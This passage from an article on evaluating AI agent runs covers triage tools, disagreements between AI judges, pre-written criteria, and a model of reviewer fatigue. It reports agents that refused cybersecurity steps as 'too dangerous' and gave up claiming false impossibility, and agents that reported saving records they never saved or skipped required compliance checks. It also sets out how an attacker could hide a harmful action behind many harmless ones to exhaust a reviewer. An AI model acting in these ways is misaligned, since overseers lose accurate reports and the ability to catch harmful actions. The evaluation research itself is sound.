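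The tool's advice can still be useful. The researchers took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi K2.6, went back to the step that the tool had identified as the cause of the failure, added the tool's advice and let the agent continue. This produced the right answer in 37 runs, compared with 20 when the agent started again. Nobody had to label steps for this test, because the questions had known answers.

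*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a talk abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Automated Information Triage, which involves experts earlier. The experts first agree on what the evaluation is meant to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Software then turns the run into a short account with a list of key decision points, each linked to its source. In the factory task, one decision point might be the agent's assumption that the company could borrow the full cost. An expert could follow the link and see that the agent had not opened the loan contracts.

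The links let an expert check the decision points on the list, but they don't lead to any that the software left out. The abstract gives no measurements and describes the validity of the software's signals as an open question.

Pilditch and colleagues ran into this problem with their own software, which used an AI model to label 580 outputs by a research agent. The model labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. Either the agent proposed very few hypotheses, or the software missed some because it gave each output only one main label. The researchers call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour didn't occur. When the model labelled each output five times, it gave the same label every time for about 82% of them, but it could have made the same mistake each time. The researchers say that checking the labels' accuracy would require independent human labels.

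The two papers and the abstract don't report any test of whether reviewers miss faults that the software doesn't flag. A fairly small test would help. Suppose experts read 30 runs in full and find 40 serious faults, 34 of which the software had flagged. Reviewers who read only the flagged passages could have caught at most 85% of those faults. The experts would miss some faults too, so it would be worth planting a few known ones.

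Reviewers may be able to find some of the passages worth reading without AI. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for the references in the agent's manuscript and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. An expert could start with those 18, although an unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented.

### Settling disagreements

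Another way to save expert time is to have cheaper graders judge every run and call in an expert only when the graders disagree, as OSReward did with its senior reviewers. This directs experts to cases in which at least one verdict is wrong, but it can still take a lot of their time. If two AI judges grade 5,000 runs and disagree on 10%, an expert who spends 20 minutes on each disputed run will need about 167 hours.

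The expert can save much of that time by looking for the cause of the disagreements. If one judge fails every memo that omits the date of a quotation and the other doesn't, a single decision about dates could settle dozens of disputes. Dubois and colleagues recommend using disagreements to revise the rubric, for example by clarifying an ambiguous category or adding a new one between two existing ones.

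A failure rate estimated only from disputed runs is also biased, because those runs weren't chosen at random. If the judges agree on the other 90% of runs, experts still need to grade a random sample of those to find out how often both judges are wrong.

### Writing the criteria before testing

Experts who write criteria and tests in advance can reuse them on every new version of an agent. If they spend 100 hours on this and the team tests 50 versions, that comes to two hours of expert time per version. But the experts have to anticipate how agents will fail, which is difficult.

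Dubois and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which agents scored surprisingly low. The researchers read some of the runs and saw agents refusing to take steps they described as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. The researchers then defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had an AI model classify the runs. The model chose the same category as a researcher in 99% of the validation cases. But when the researchers reviewed the results, they found that some agents had given up and claimed the task was impossible, so they broadened one of the definitions. They would probably not have thought of that case before reading any runs.

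In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that experts do almost all their work before testing begins. The name distinguishes this approach from having a person make each decision, or watch the system and step in when needed. Experts write situations designed to trip the agent up, scoring guidelines, rules for checking the log, and descriptions of the viewpoints that AI judges should take. Software then runs the tests and scores the results as often as needed. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes that software, and so has an interest in the proposal's success.

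Bousetouane's study covers 47 combinations of agent and testing setup in finance, healthcare and programming, with ten 50-turn runs of each, for a total of 23,500 agent turns. Some agents reported saving or updating a record without calling the tool that does so, and some skipped compliance checks that their instructions required. A program can confirm both faults from the log. The study separates these faults from the AI judges' scores, which depend more on the choice of judge model.

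These results show that software can apply expert-written rules many times and find real faults. But we can't tell from the number of turns how much expert work the rules replace, because that number doesn't show what they miss. A good test would be to have experts read a random sample of the same runs and count the serious faults the rules missed.

### When more review makes things worse

Reviewers get tired, so giving them more to check can make them less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions while it works. Software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

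chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

When C is 25, for example, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews. Turan applied the model to 125 actions and looked for the share that the software should send for review.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
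|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing every action is worse than reviewing the optimal share. At that share, the software lets some dangerous actions through unchecked, but the reviewer is more alert when checking the rest.

Turan simulated all the reviewers with the formula, and says the result follows from the assumption that they tire. The model therefore shows that reviewing less can be safer, but not how many reviews a real person can do before further reviewing makes things less safe. Turan labelled two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. In a separate exercise, three AI personas labelled the same actions and reached a kappa of only 0.52, so it is debatable which actions count as dangerous.

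The same model suggests that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action behind many harmless ones. When C is 25 and the attacker uses 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time if the software sends 88% of routine actions for review. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is still alert and the attack fails. The attacker can get around this by adding more harmless actions, but the reviewer begins to tire only after about 100.

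Experts who grade finished runs spend much longer on each one, and nobody has fitted a curve like this to their work. If they tire in a similar way, the order of the runs matters, because a team that grades the suspicious runs first and the random sample last would base its failure rate on its least careful grading. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling random and selected runs into one queue.
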